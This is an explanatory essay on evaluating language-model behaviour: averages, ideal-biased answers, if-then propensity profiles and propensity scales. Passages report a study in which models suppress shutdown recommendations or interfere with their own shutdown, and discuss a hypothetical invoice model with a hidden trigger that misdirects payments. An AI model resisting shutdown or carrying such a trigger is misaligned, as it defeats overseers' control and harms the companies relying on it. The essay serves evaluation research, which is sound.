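The last column comes from multiplying together the shares of all 4,063 men who were average on each measurement. More men were average on all of the first few measurements than this calculation predicts, because body measurements are related (a man with an average chest is more likely to have an average waist). But nobody was average on all ten.

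The result depends partly on the width of the band. If ten traits are independent and "average" means the middle half, the share of people who are average on all ten is

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

or about four of Daniels's men. If "average" means the middle 90%, the share rises to 35%. Daniels had a practical reason for his narrow band, which for most measurements was about as wide as a clothing size. An evaluator needs a similar reason for deciding how far a reply can differ from the average and still count as typical.

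The same arithmetic applies when doctors order many tests. Boorse (2022), in *The Meaning of Clinical Normality*, criticises the term "normal range" for test results, partly because the range is the middle 95% of values from apparently healthy people, and 95% is an arbitrary choice. If 20 such tests were independent, a healthy person would have a 36% chance of falling within the range on all of them, so most healthy people would have at least one "abnormal" result.

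Daniels advised designers to use the range of measurements instead of the average. A doorway as high as the average airman, who was about 5 feet 9 inches tall, would make roughly half of the men stoop. A doorway 6 feet 1 inch high would let 95% of them through upright. Similarly, a company deciding how much screen space to give a chatbot's replies should find the length that 95% of them stay under, since space for a reply of average length would cut off many.

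Suppose an evaluator describes a model's replies by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a reply contains a list, a warning or a closing question. If each feature takes its usual value in 80% of replies, independently of the others, only about 11% of replies have the usual value for all ten. Like the run of 100 heads in the coin example, that combination is more common than any other, but most replies differ from it in at least one feature.

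A dominant pattern exists when each feature is nearly constant. If each of the ten usual values holds in 99% of replies instead of 80%, about 90% of replies match on all ten. A dominant pattern also exists when features occur together. If a model refuses a request in 90% of replies, and every refusal is short, apologetic and free of lists, then at least 90% of replies share all these features. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the model refuses, she has a single feature to count, so the airmen's problem doesn't arise. In these cases the argument from sampling succeeds, as long as "normal" means common and the evaluator says which prompts she used.

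### Rare behaviour that is characteristic

Generics are sentences that describe a kind of thing without saying how many of its members fit the description, such as "tigers have stripes". In *Generics: Cognition and Acquisition* (2008), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie shows that frequency is a poor guide to which generics people accept. They accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although very few mosquitoes do. They accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although only female ducks lay eggs. They also reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are.

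Leslie argues that people generalise from a few cases when a property is striking, especially when it is dangerous, provided that other members of the kind are disposed to have it too. People say that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus because, although most don't, they are disposed to. People say that ducks lay eggs because they readily generalise about how a kind of animal reproduces, and male ducks aren't counterexamples because they have no other way of producing young.

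By the same reasoning, people might accept "this model blackmails its users" if it did so in one session in a million. Blackmail is dangerous, and because every session runs on the same weights, the model might well do it again in the same situation. Inferring a general disposition from a few cases may even be safer for a model than for mosquitoes, which differ from each other. But the sentence doesn't indicate how often the behaviour occurs, and a reader who took it to mean that most sessions involve blackmail would be wrong by a factor of at least 500,000.

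Leslie's examples show that a behaviour can be characteristic without being common. They don't show that an uncommon behaviour can be normal, since nobody would say that a normal mosquito carries the West Nile virus. So someone who equates normal behaviour with majority behaviour can accept everything Leslie says about generics. They would only have to reject the inference from "the model almost never does this" to "this isn't characteristic of the model", which evaluators may be tempted to make.

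### The average and the ideal

Research on how people use the word "normal" challenges the first premise more directly. In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe compared what people considered average, ideal and normal in everyday matters such as watching television. Judgements of what was normal depended on both the average and the ideal. Someone who thinks that people watch four hours of television a day on average and that two would be ideal might say that three is normal.

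Bear and Knobe found the same mixture in judgements about what makes a good example of a category. One of their short descriptions was of a 30-year-old high-school teacher who basically knows her material but is boring to listen to and not particularly fond of her job. She might be close to the average teacher but still seem a poor example of one, because people think teachers ought to inspire their students.

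Boorse disagrees that "normal" has an evaluative meaning. He argues that outside technical uses it always means typical in some way, whereas the physician Edmond Murphy had listed seven senses, including "most representative", "harmless" and "ideal". For Boorse, any value judgement comes from the context. For example, "Temperatures have been abnormally high" means the same in Miami in August as in a northern town in January, though it is bad news in Miami and perhaps good news in the northern town.

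Boorse also observes that "normal" can mean "at least typical" or "at most typical". A politician who promises a return to normal crime levels isn't promising to prevent unusually low ones. The second sense might explain Bear and Knobe's result without making an ideal part of the word's meaning. If a normal amount of television is at most a typical amount, then two hours is as normal as four, and someone who has to give a single number may reasonably choose three.

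An evaluator has the same practical problem on either view. When people say what is normal, their answer can be an estimate of the average that is biased towards what they consider good.

### The same pull in language models

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, looked for this bias in the answers of language models. They invented a hobby called glubbing, so that a model couldn't rely on anything it had learned in training. The prompt listed the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and gave each person a grade from A+ to D-. In one version the grades rose with the number of hours, in another they fell, and in a third the best grades went to the hours nearest the mean. The researchers asked GPT-4 to pick a sample number of glubbing hours, and separately asked it for the average. They repeated this 100 times for each version:

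| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 reported the average almost exactly in every version, so a failure to work out the average doesn't explain the shifts in its picks. The shift was much larger when low numbers had the best grades, and it is unclear why. The shift persisted even with a prompt explicitly meant to remove the bias, and it disappeared when the grades were random or absent. This weighs against the objection that the grades hinted at the kind of number the researchers wanted.

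The researchers then tested 15 models on 500 real quantities from ten areas of life. In separate prompts, they asked for the average, the ideal, and "the number", for example of hours of television a person watches in a day. After excluding failed prompts and quantities whose average and ideal were the same, they had 444 results for GPT-4. In 304 of these (68%), the answer for "the number" fell on the ideal side of the average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

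For the other models, the share ranged from 54% to 78%. It was generally higher for larger models and for those further trained to follow instructions. But most of the purely pretrained models also showed the bias, so instruction training seems to strengthen it more than create it.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the glubbing experiment. For example, a few people watch television for most of the day, which raises the mean above what the majority watch. An unbiased draw would then usually fall below the mean, and the ideal probably lies below it too. Some of the 68% may therefore come from skewed distributions rather than a pull towards an ideal. The glubbing hours came from a symmetrical curve, which rules out this explanation in that experiment. The averages in the larger test are also the models' own estimates, and Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't need them to be correct.

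In one test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times in weeks for 35 sets of four symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate differed from its own stated average in the direction of the ideal, which was usually the shorter time. If the stated averages were right, a hospital that used these estimates to plan its beds would tend to expect patients to leave too soon.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Bear and Knobe's test of good examples, with six descriptions for each of eight categories. In 39 of 46 cases, its rating of how good an example a description was differed from its "average" rating in the direction of its "ideal" rating. For high-school teachers, the mean ratings were 2.75 for being average, 3.66 for being ideal and 3.86 for being a good example. The mean good-example rating was higher than both of the others in six of the eight categories, whereas it should lie between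 them if a good example were simply a mixture of the average and the ideal. The test therefore supports a bias toward the ideal but doesn't show how the average and the ideal combine.

An evaluator couldn't remove this bias by assuming that models have human ideals, because there was almost no correlation (−0.02) between the size of the shift for each quantity in people and in models. The researchers used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

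### Asking a model what is typical

Asking a model how it typically behaves, or asking a judge model which of 20 transcripts is the most typical, may be a poor substitute for counting. Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't test questions like these, but their results are a good reason to distrust the answers. Suppose the tested model is curt in 14 of the 20 transcripts and patient in 6. A judge might choose a patient one because people expect a good assistant to be patient. The evaluator would then publish an unrepresentative example that makes the model look better than it is.

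Asking the judge to flag "abnormal" replies could mislead her in a similar way. The judge might flag the curt replies because they are bad, even though most replies are curt. If she took the flags as a sign of rarity, she would wrongly conclude that curt replies were unusual.

The judge also needs to know whose behaviour is the standard. In the Turing test, a person exchanges messages with a machine and another person and tries to tell them apart. Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that this is a test of average human intelligence, mistakes included. Developers, however, usually want correct answers, which no person gives every time. Perfect spelling is therefore normal for a chatbot but unusual for a person, so a judge could reasonably call the same flawless reply normal or abnormal, depending on the standard.

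Kabbach adds that the people in Turing's test are competing to seem human, so they may behave as they think a normal person should instead of as they normally would. A model describing its own habits might do something similar if its training has rewarded it for presenting itself as a good assistant.

In the glubbing experiment, GPT-4 was accurate when the researchers asked for the average but biased when they asked it to pick a sample. This suggests that an evaluator would do better to leave "typical" and "normal" out of the judge's instructions and ask about a specific feature of each transcript, such as whether the assistant answered the question or how many warnings it gave. She can then count the labels herself, and correct for the judge's errors if she has measured them. In the example, an accurate judge would label each transcript as curt or patient, and she would report that 14 of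 the 20 were curt.

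## Describing a model by its propensities instead of one rate

The main alternative to a single rate is to describe what the model does under different conditions. Even an accurate count of curt replies may leave out what a user most needs to know, such as whether the model is curt with everyone or only with people who make spelling mistakes.

### If-then profiles

Psychologists traditionally averaged a person's behaviour over many situations and treated the differences between situations as noise. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, tried to explain how behaviour can vary while personality stays the same. They proposed that people differ in which beliefs, feelings and goals come to mind most easily, and in how these connect to each other and to features of a situation. One employee might argue when her manager criticises her but go quiet when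 a colleague does, and another might do the reverse. If both patterns persist, the two have different personalities even though they argue equally often. Psychologists call such a pattern an if-then profile. The idea went against accepted views at first, according to *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves*, but considerable evidence now supports it.

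An if-then profile is much like a norm of reaction, and an evaluator can draw one up for a model. Here are two invented models that sometimes exaggerate a client's achievements. The evaluator has tested them on ten equally common kinds of document:

| | Grant applications | Each of the nine other kinds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Model B | 50% | 0% | 5% |

A charity that uses the model only for grant applications would see ten times as many exaggerations with B as with A, while a company that never writes grant applications would see none with B. B is also easier to supervise, because someone who checks every grant application, a tenth of all documents, will see all of B's exaggerations but only a tenth of A's.

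Twenty runs of each kind of document would be enough to tell the models apart. Each model would exaggerate in about 10 of its 200 documents, but all of B's cases would be grant applications. The within-scenario correlation would also distinguish A from B, but it wouldn't show which kind of document B exaggerates in. A third model that exaggerated in half of its product descriptions and nowhere else would have the same correlation as B.

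### Which conditions change the rate

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured something close to an if-then profile for 23 models. The researchers, also at the AI Security Institute, built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommends shutting down an AI project. They then varied 12 conditions independently. These included whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the humans, whether the prompt told it to act independently, and the date in the scenario. They collected 628,653 samples and fitted a logistic regression:

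$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the unwanted action, $b$ is a baseline for one model in one scenario, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of condition $i$. The regression measures effects on the odds, $P/(1-P)$. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that changes in a rate are more informative than the rate itself. Suppose a new model rarely interferes with its own shutdown. It may have little tendency to preserve itself, or little tendency to interfere with anything that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. An evaluator can learn more by comparing how often the model interferes when interfering would preserve it and when it wouldn't.

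Goals stated in the prompt and conflicts between the model's goals and people's had some of the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where either had a clear effect on one model in one scenario, it made the unwanted action more common, which suggests a general tendency. Other effects differed between model families. Adding irrelevant material to the scenario made unwanted actions more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's.

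A conditional rate still needs interpretation. In one scenario, a user asks the model to send an urgent email about a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as the unwanted action. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email unless goals conflicted. But the researchers read the transcripts with a conflict and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable.

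The method also has to avoid bias from revising the scenarios. The first versions typically produced no unwanted actions, so the team revised them until some appeared. If an evaluator revises only the version in which the model faces a threat, she will keep wording that happens to produce unwanted actions when the threat is present. Removing the threat will then probably reduce the rate even if threats have no general effect. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their revisions on random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. They acknowledge that the results still come from scenarios optimised to produce misbehaviour and may not carry over to more natural ones.

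### A scale with two limits

A list of conditions and effects describes the scenarios an evaluator has tried. To predict behaviour on new tasks, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), puts models and tasks on a common scale. The method extends item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. That theory gives each test taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$:

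$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The number $a$ sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. If $a$ is 1 and the ability is 2 units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%.

More ability never hurts in this formula, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. In one of the paper's examples, the model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A slightly overcautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. The question therefore has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and a model does well if its propensity lies in the ideal band between them. The formula, which the paper calls bilogistic, multiplies two logistic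 curves:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

The first curve drops when the propensity is too low, and the second drops when it is too high. Dividing by $\sigma(a'r)^2$ makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The adjusted slope $a'$ makes the curves steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at each limit close to 50%. On a scale where positive numbers mean caution, the money question has limits of −3 and 1. With $a = 1$, a model at −1 succeeds every time, while models at 0, 1 and 2 succeed 90%, 54% and 17% of the time, respectively.

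If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for ability. A single midpoint couldn't replace the two limits, because it can be 0 both for a question on which any attitude to risk succeeds and for one that requires perfect neutrality.

In ordinary item response theory, researchers estimate the difficulty of questions from many people's answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set the limits instead. It read each question together with a rubric that describes seven levels of the propensity, from −3 to +3, and judged at which levels a test taker would still choose the right option more than half the time. To estimate a model's propensity, the researchers then look for the value of $\theta$ that makes its actual results most probable:

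$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \left[\,y_i \log p_i(\theta) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i(\theta))\,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the model succeeds on question $i$ and 0 if it fails, and $p_i(\theta)$ is the probability of success that the bilogistic formula gives. If a model succeeds on questions with limits of −3 and 2 but fails on those with limits of −3 and 0, its propensity is probably between 0 and 2.

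The researchers wrote a few hundred questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They tested 12 models with no system prompt and with seven system prompts that asked for different levels of the propensity. The requested and measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. The exception was introversion, for which only 4 of the 12 models reached that figure. Like Bloom's test on models with known quirks, this is good evidence that the measured level moves in the right direction when a model is pushed strongly.

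### What propensities add to capability scores

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also trained programs, called assessors, to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. The basic assessor used 18 ratings of the question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of science. The extended assessor also used the question's limits on one or more propensities.

The first experiment used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half the questions had no answer in the passage, so a model that always answers would do badly. The assessors were scored by AUROC, the probability that an assessor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adding propensities usually raised AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03. When Gemma 3 was told to answer beyond its knowledge, AUROC rose from 0.815 to 0.864. For GPT-4o under the same instructions, it fell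 slightly, from 0.633 to 0.627.

The researchers then tried six existing tests that weren't designed with propensities in mind, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the assessor had trained on five tests and had to predict results on the sixth, propensities raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, so the assessor ranked about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. They helped for 10 of 12 models. When the assessor had already seen other questions from the same tests, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

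In these experiments, the assessors received extra information about the questions but not each model's estimated $\theta$. They learned each model's habits from its successes and failures. The gains therefore show that a question's propensity limits help predict success. They are less direct evidence that a $\theta$ measured on one set of questions predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### A battery of 28 propensities

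*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the method from 4 propensities to 28, including risk aversion, impatience, needs, personality traits, and values such as tradition and security. Each propensity has a rubric. The rubric for cooperativeness, for example, describes a drone ordered to lift a heavy beam with five others. Only an extremely uncooperative model would try to lift it alone. The battery also has 8,376 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o wrote. In each question, one option serves the stated goal, one expresses the propensity, and one is wrong for some other reason.

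Each question is meant to separate two neighbouring levels of a propensity. To check this, the team had GPT-5.1 judge the limits without seeing the intended ones. Both limits matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%. Even an error of one level can matter a lot, because the questions are supposed to separate neighbouring levels. Agreement also varied greatly between propensities, with exact matches for 62% of the questions on cooperativeness and 6% of those on psychopathy.

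Agreement between two language models doesn't establish that the limits are right, and the team says there is no ground truth to compare them with. The battery doesn't yet include an estimate of any model's propensities. Its questions also test single choices, so further research is needed to tell whether the results hold for agents or over long conversations.

### Dispositions that don't show

A propensity is a kind of disposition, like solubility. A sugar cube that never gets wet is still soluble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. The obvious explanation is that "soluble" means the cube would dissolve if someone put it in water.

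Most philosophers now reject this simple analysis, according to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, mainly because of two kinds of counterexample. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who protects a fragile glass and will change its structure the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile now, but it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish. In the other kind, something masks the disposition without removing it. Arsenic taken with an antidote is still poisonous, although it does no harm.

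Lewis revised the analysis so that an object's disposition depends on what would happen if the object kept the property underlying it. This handles the sorcerer case, where the sorcerer changes the glass, but not the antidote case, where the arsenic stays the same.

Both problems can arise with language models. Suppose a model writes malware in response to 30% of requests for it, and a filter blocks all of these replies. The filter masks the model's disposition, so an evaluator who samples the filtered product will measure 0%, while a customer who runs the same weights without the filter will get malware from 30% of such requests. A provider that moves suspicious conversations to a safer model acts more like the sorcerer. An evaluator has to test the original model with the switching turned off to find out what it would have done.

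Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the object itself, which affects how to describe a model that refuses to write malware because of its training. If masks can be internal, the training may only be masking a disposition to write malware; otherwise, it has removed the disposition. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by stating the conditions. She might report that the model refuses ordinary requests but complies with 40% of them after a small amount of further training, which a customer with access to the weights would want to know.

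### A model with one rare trigger

Suppose a model pays invoices for thousands of companies. It always sends the money to the wrong account when an invoice contains one particular 12-digit reference number, and it pays all other invoices correctly. That number appears in one invoice in 10 million, so the model pays 99.99999% of invoices correctly.

A model that misdirects one payment in 10 million at random has the same average failure rate. But anyone who discovers the number that triggers the failure in the first model can make it misdirect as many payments as they like, so its rate stays low only if nobody exploits the trigger. If the trigger were a date instead, the model's record would be perfect until that day, when every copy would start to fail at once.

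If an evaluator samples a million ordinary invoices and finds no errors, she can conclude that the average failure rate on such invoices is probably below about 3 in a million, which is useful for estimating the companies' current losses. But her sample has only about a 10% chance of including the trigger, so she learns almost nothing about what the model does when the trigger appears.

If she already suspects which number is the trigger, a small sample is enough to test it. If all 20 runs with that number fail, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate with the trigger is at least 86%. If none fail, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 14%. Finding the number is the hard part, because there are a trillion possible 12-digit numbers, and testing a thousand every second would take about 32 years.

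Other triggers are much easier to find. Suppose the model fails only when the supplier is new, the currency is foreign and it is the last day of the month. This combination may be rare in real traffic, but if the evaluator randomly includes each condition in half of her scenarios, all three will occur together in about one scenario in eight. Varying the conditions can therefore reveal a trigger that ordinary sampling would probably miss, provided she thought to include each condition. To find a trigger that is an arbitrary number, she would probably need other evidence, such as the model's training data.

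Järviniemi and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers could manipulate models into any behaviour with a scenario crafted for the purpose. If so, every model would have some trigger, and the existence of one would reveal little about a particular model. How easily someone could discover and supply the trigger, and who would be harmed, would matter more. For example, a chatbot that insults a user only after he pastes in 10,000 exact characters poses little danger.

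### Whether one scale is enough

Placing a model at a single point on a scale assumes that its behaviour varies along one dimension and that the questions have a stable order. If a model is cautious enough to turn down a tempting gamble, it should also turn down less tempting ones. A model that gambles with a company's money but never with a patient's health breaks this rule, and its average position on the scale would not describe how it behaves in either case.

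Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' own results give some support to this objection. They report a pseudo-$R^2$ for each estimate, which is close to 1 when the fitted curve accounts for the results and close to 0 when it explains almost nothing. For caution about risk without a system prompt, the figure was 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12 models. When the prompt demanded an absolute preference for certainty, it was above 0.8 for all 12, but when the prompt demanded an absolute preference for the largest possible gain, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.71. So on this propensity the scale worked consistently well only for models under instructions to be extremely cautious, and an evaluator usually wants to describe a model without such instructions. (A poor fit can have other causes, such as wrong limits.)

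Some of the estimates were also in a strange order. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for caution with no system prompt, apparently more reckless than when it was instructed to seek the largest possible gain (−0.27). A small Qwen model instructed to strongly prefer risk scored 3.64, beyond the cautious end of the scale.

Even a consistent score doesn't establish that a model has the trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) points out that systematic answers can come from a response bias, a reaction to the answer format instead of the question's content. A model that tends to agree with any statement would look sociable on a questionnaire where agreement counts as sociable. Evaluators can check for this by reversing some of the statements.

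There is also some evidence for general traits. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model for features connected to five personality traits, using pairs of sentences that described opposite reactions to the same situation. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 unconscientious ones, and the contrast persisted when they reworded the sentences. Strengthening or weakening the features shifted the model's choices in the expected directions across a separate set of situations. This suggests that one internal feature can affect behaviour in many contexts. It doesn't show that these features explain most of the variation in an unaltered model's behaviour, as a single score would require.

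So evaluators have to check whether one scale is enough for each propensity. If the fit is poor, they can estimate separate values for money and health, for example, or report a spread as well as a position. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that future versions might give each model two parameters instead of one.

### How far to divide the conditions

A profile still has the reference class problem, because its conditions can always be divided further. Model B exaggerates in half of its grant applications, but perhaps it does so in all applications for medical research and in none for the arts.

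Personality psychologists have the same problem with situations, and some respond by describing them with a few general features. *Situation Change*, for example, uses eight dimensions, including duty, adversity and sociality. The regression in *Propensity Inference* takes a similar approach. Its 12 conditions each have 2 to 8 possible values, which gives about 7.4 million combinations. But the regression needs only 41 effects, plus a baseline for each model and scenario, because it assumes that each condition changes the odds by the same factor whatever the other conditions are.

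That assumption is convenient but can hide a failure that needs several conditions at once. The invoice model fails only when a new supplier, a foreign currency and a month-end occur together. The regression would show that each condition raises the risk somewhat, but not that any two are safe without the third. An evaluator can add terms for combinations, but there are far more combinations than she can test. A reasonable rule is to keep a finer division only if it improves predictions on prompts she didn't use to create it.

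### When an average is enough

A profile is also harder to act on than a number. If one model is worse at medical questions and another at legal ones, a buyer can't tell from the profiles alone which to buy. But she can turn each profile into a number by applying her own weights. If 30% of her documents are grant applications, model B will exaggerate in 15% of all her documents and model A in 5%. She can't recover either profile from a published average of 5%. She can also give more weight to the conditions in which a failure would do the most harm.

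An average rate is enough when the mix of prompts is known and stable, each failure has about the same consequences, and nobody can gain by deliberately causing failures. For example, a company might send a chat to a human adviser whenever its chatbot refuses to help. If the chatbot refuses in 5% of 10,000 daily chats, the company needs enough staff for about 500 chats, whether the refusals are spread evenly or concentrated in a few topics. But if most refusals occur in Spanish conversations, the company also needs to know that so it can hire enough Spanish-speaking advisers.
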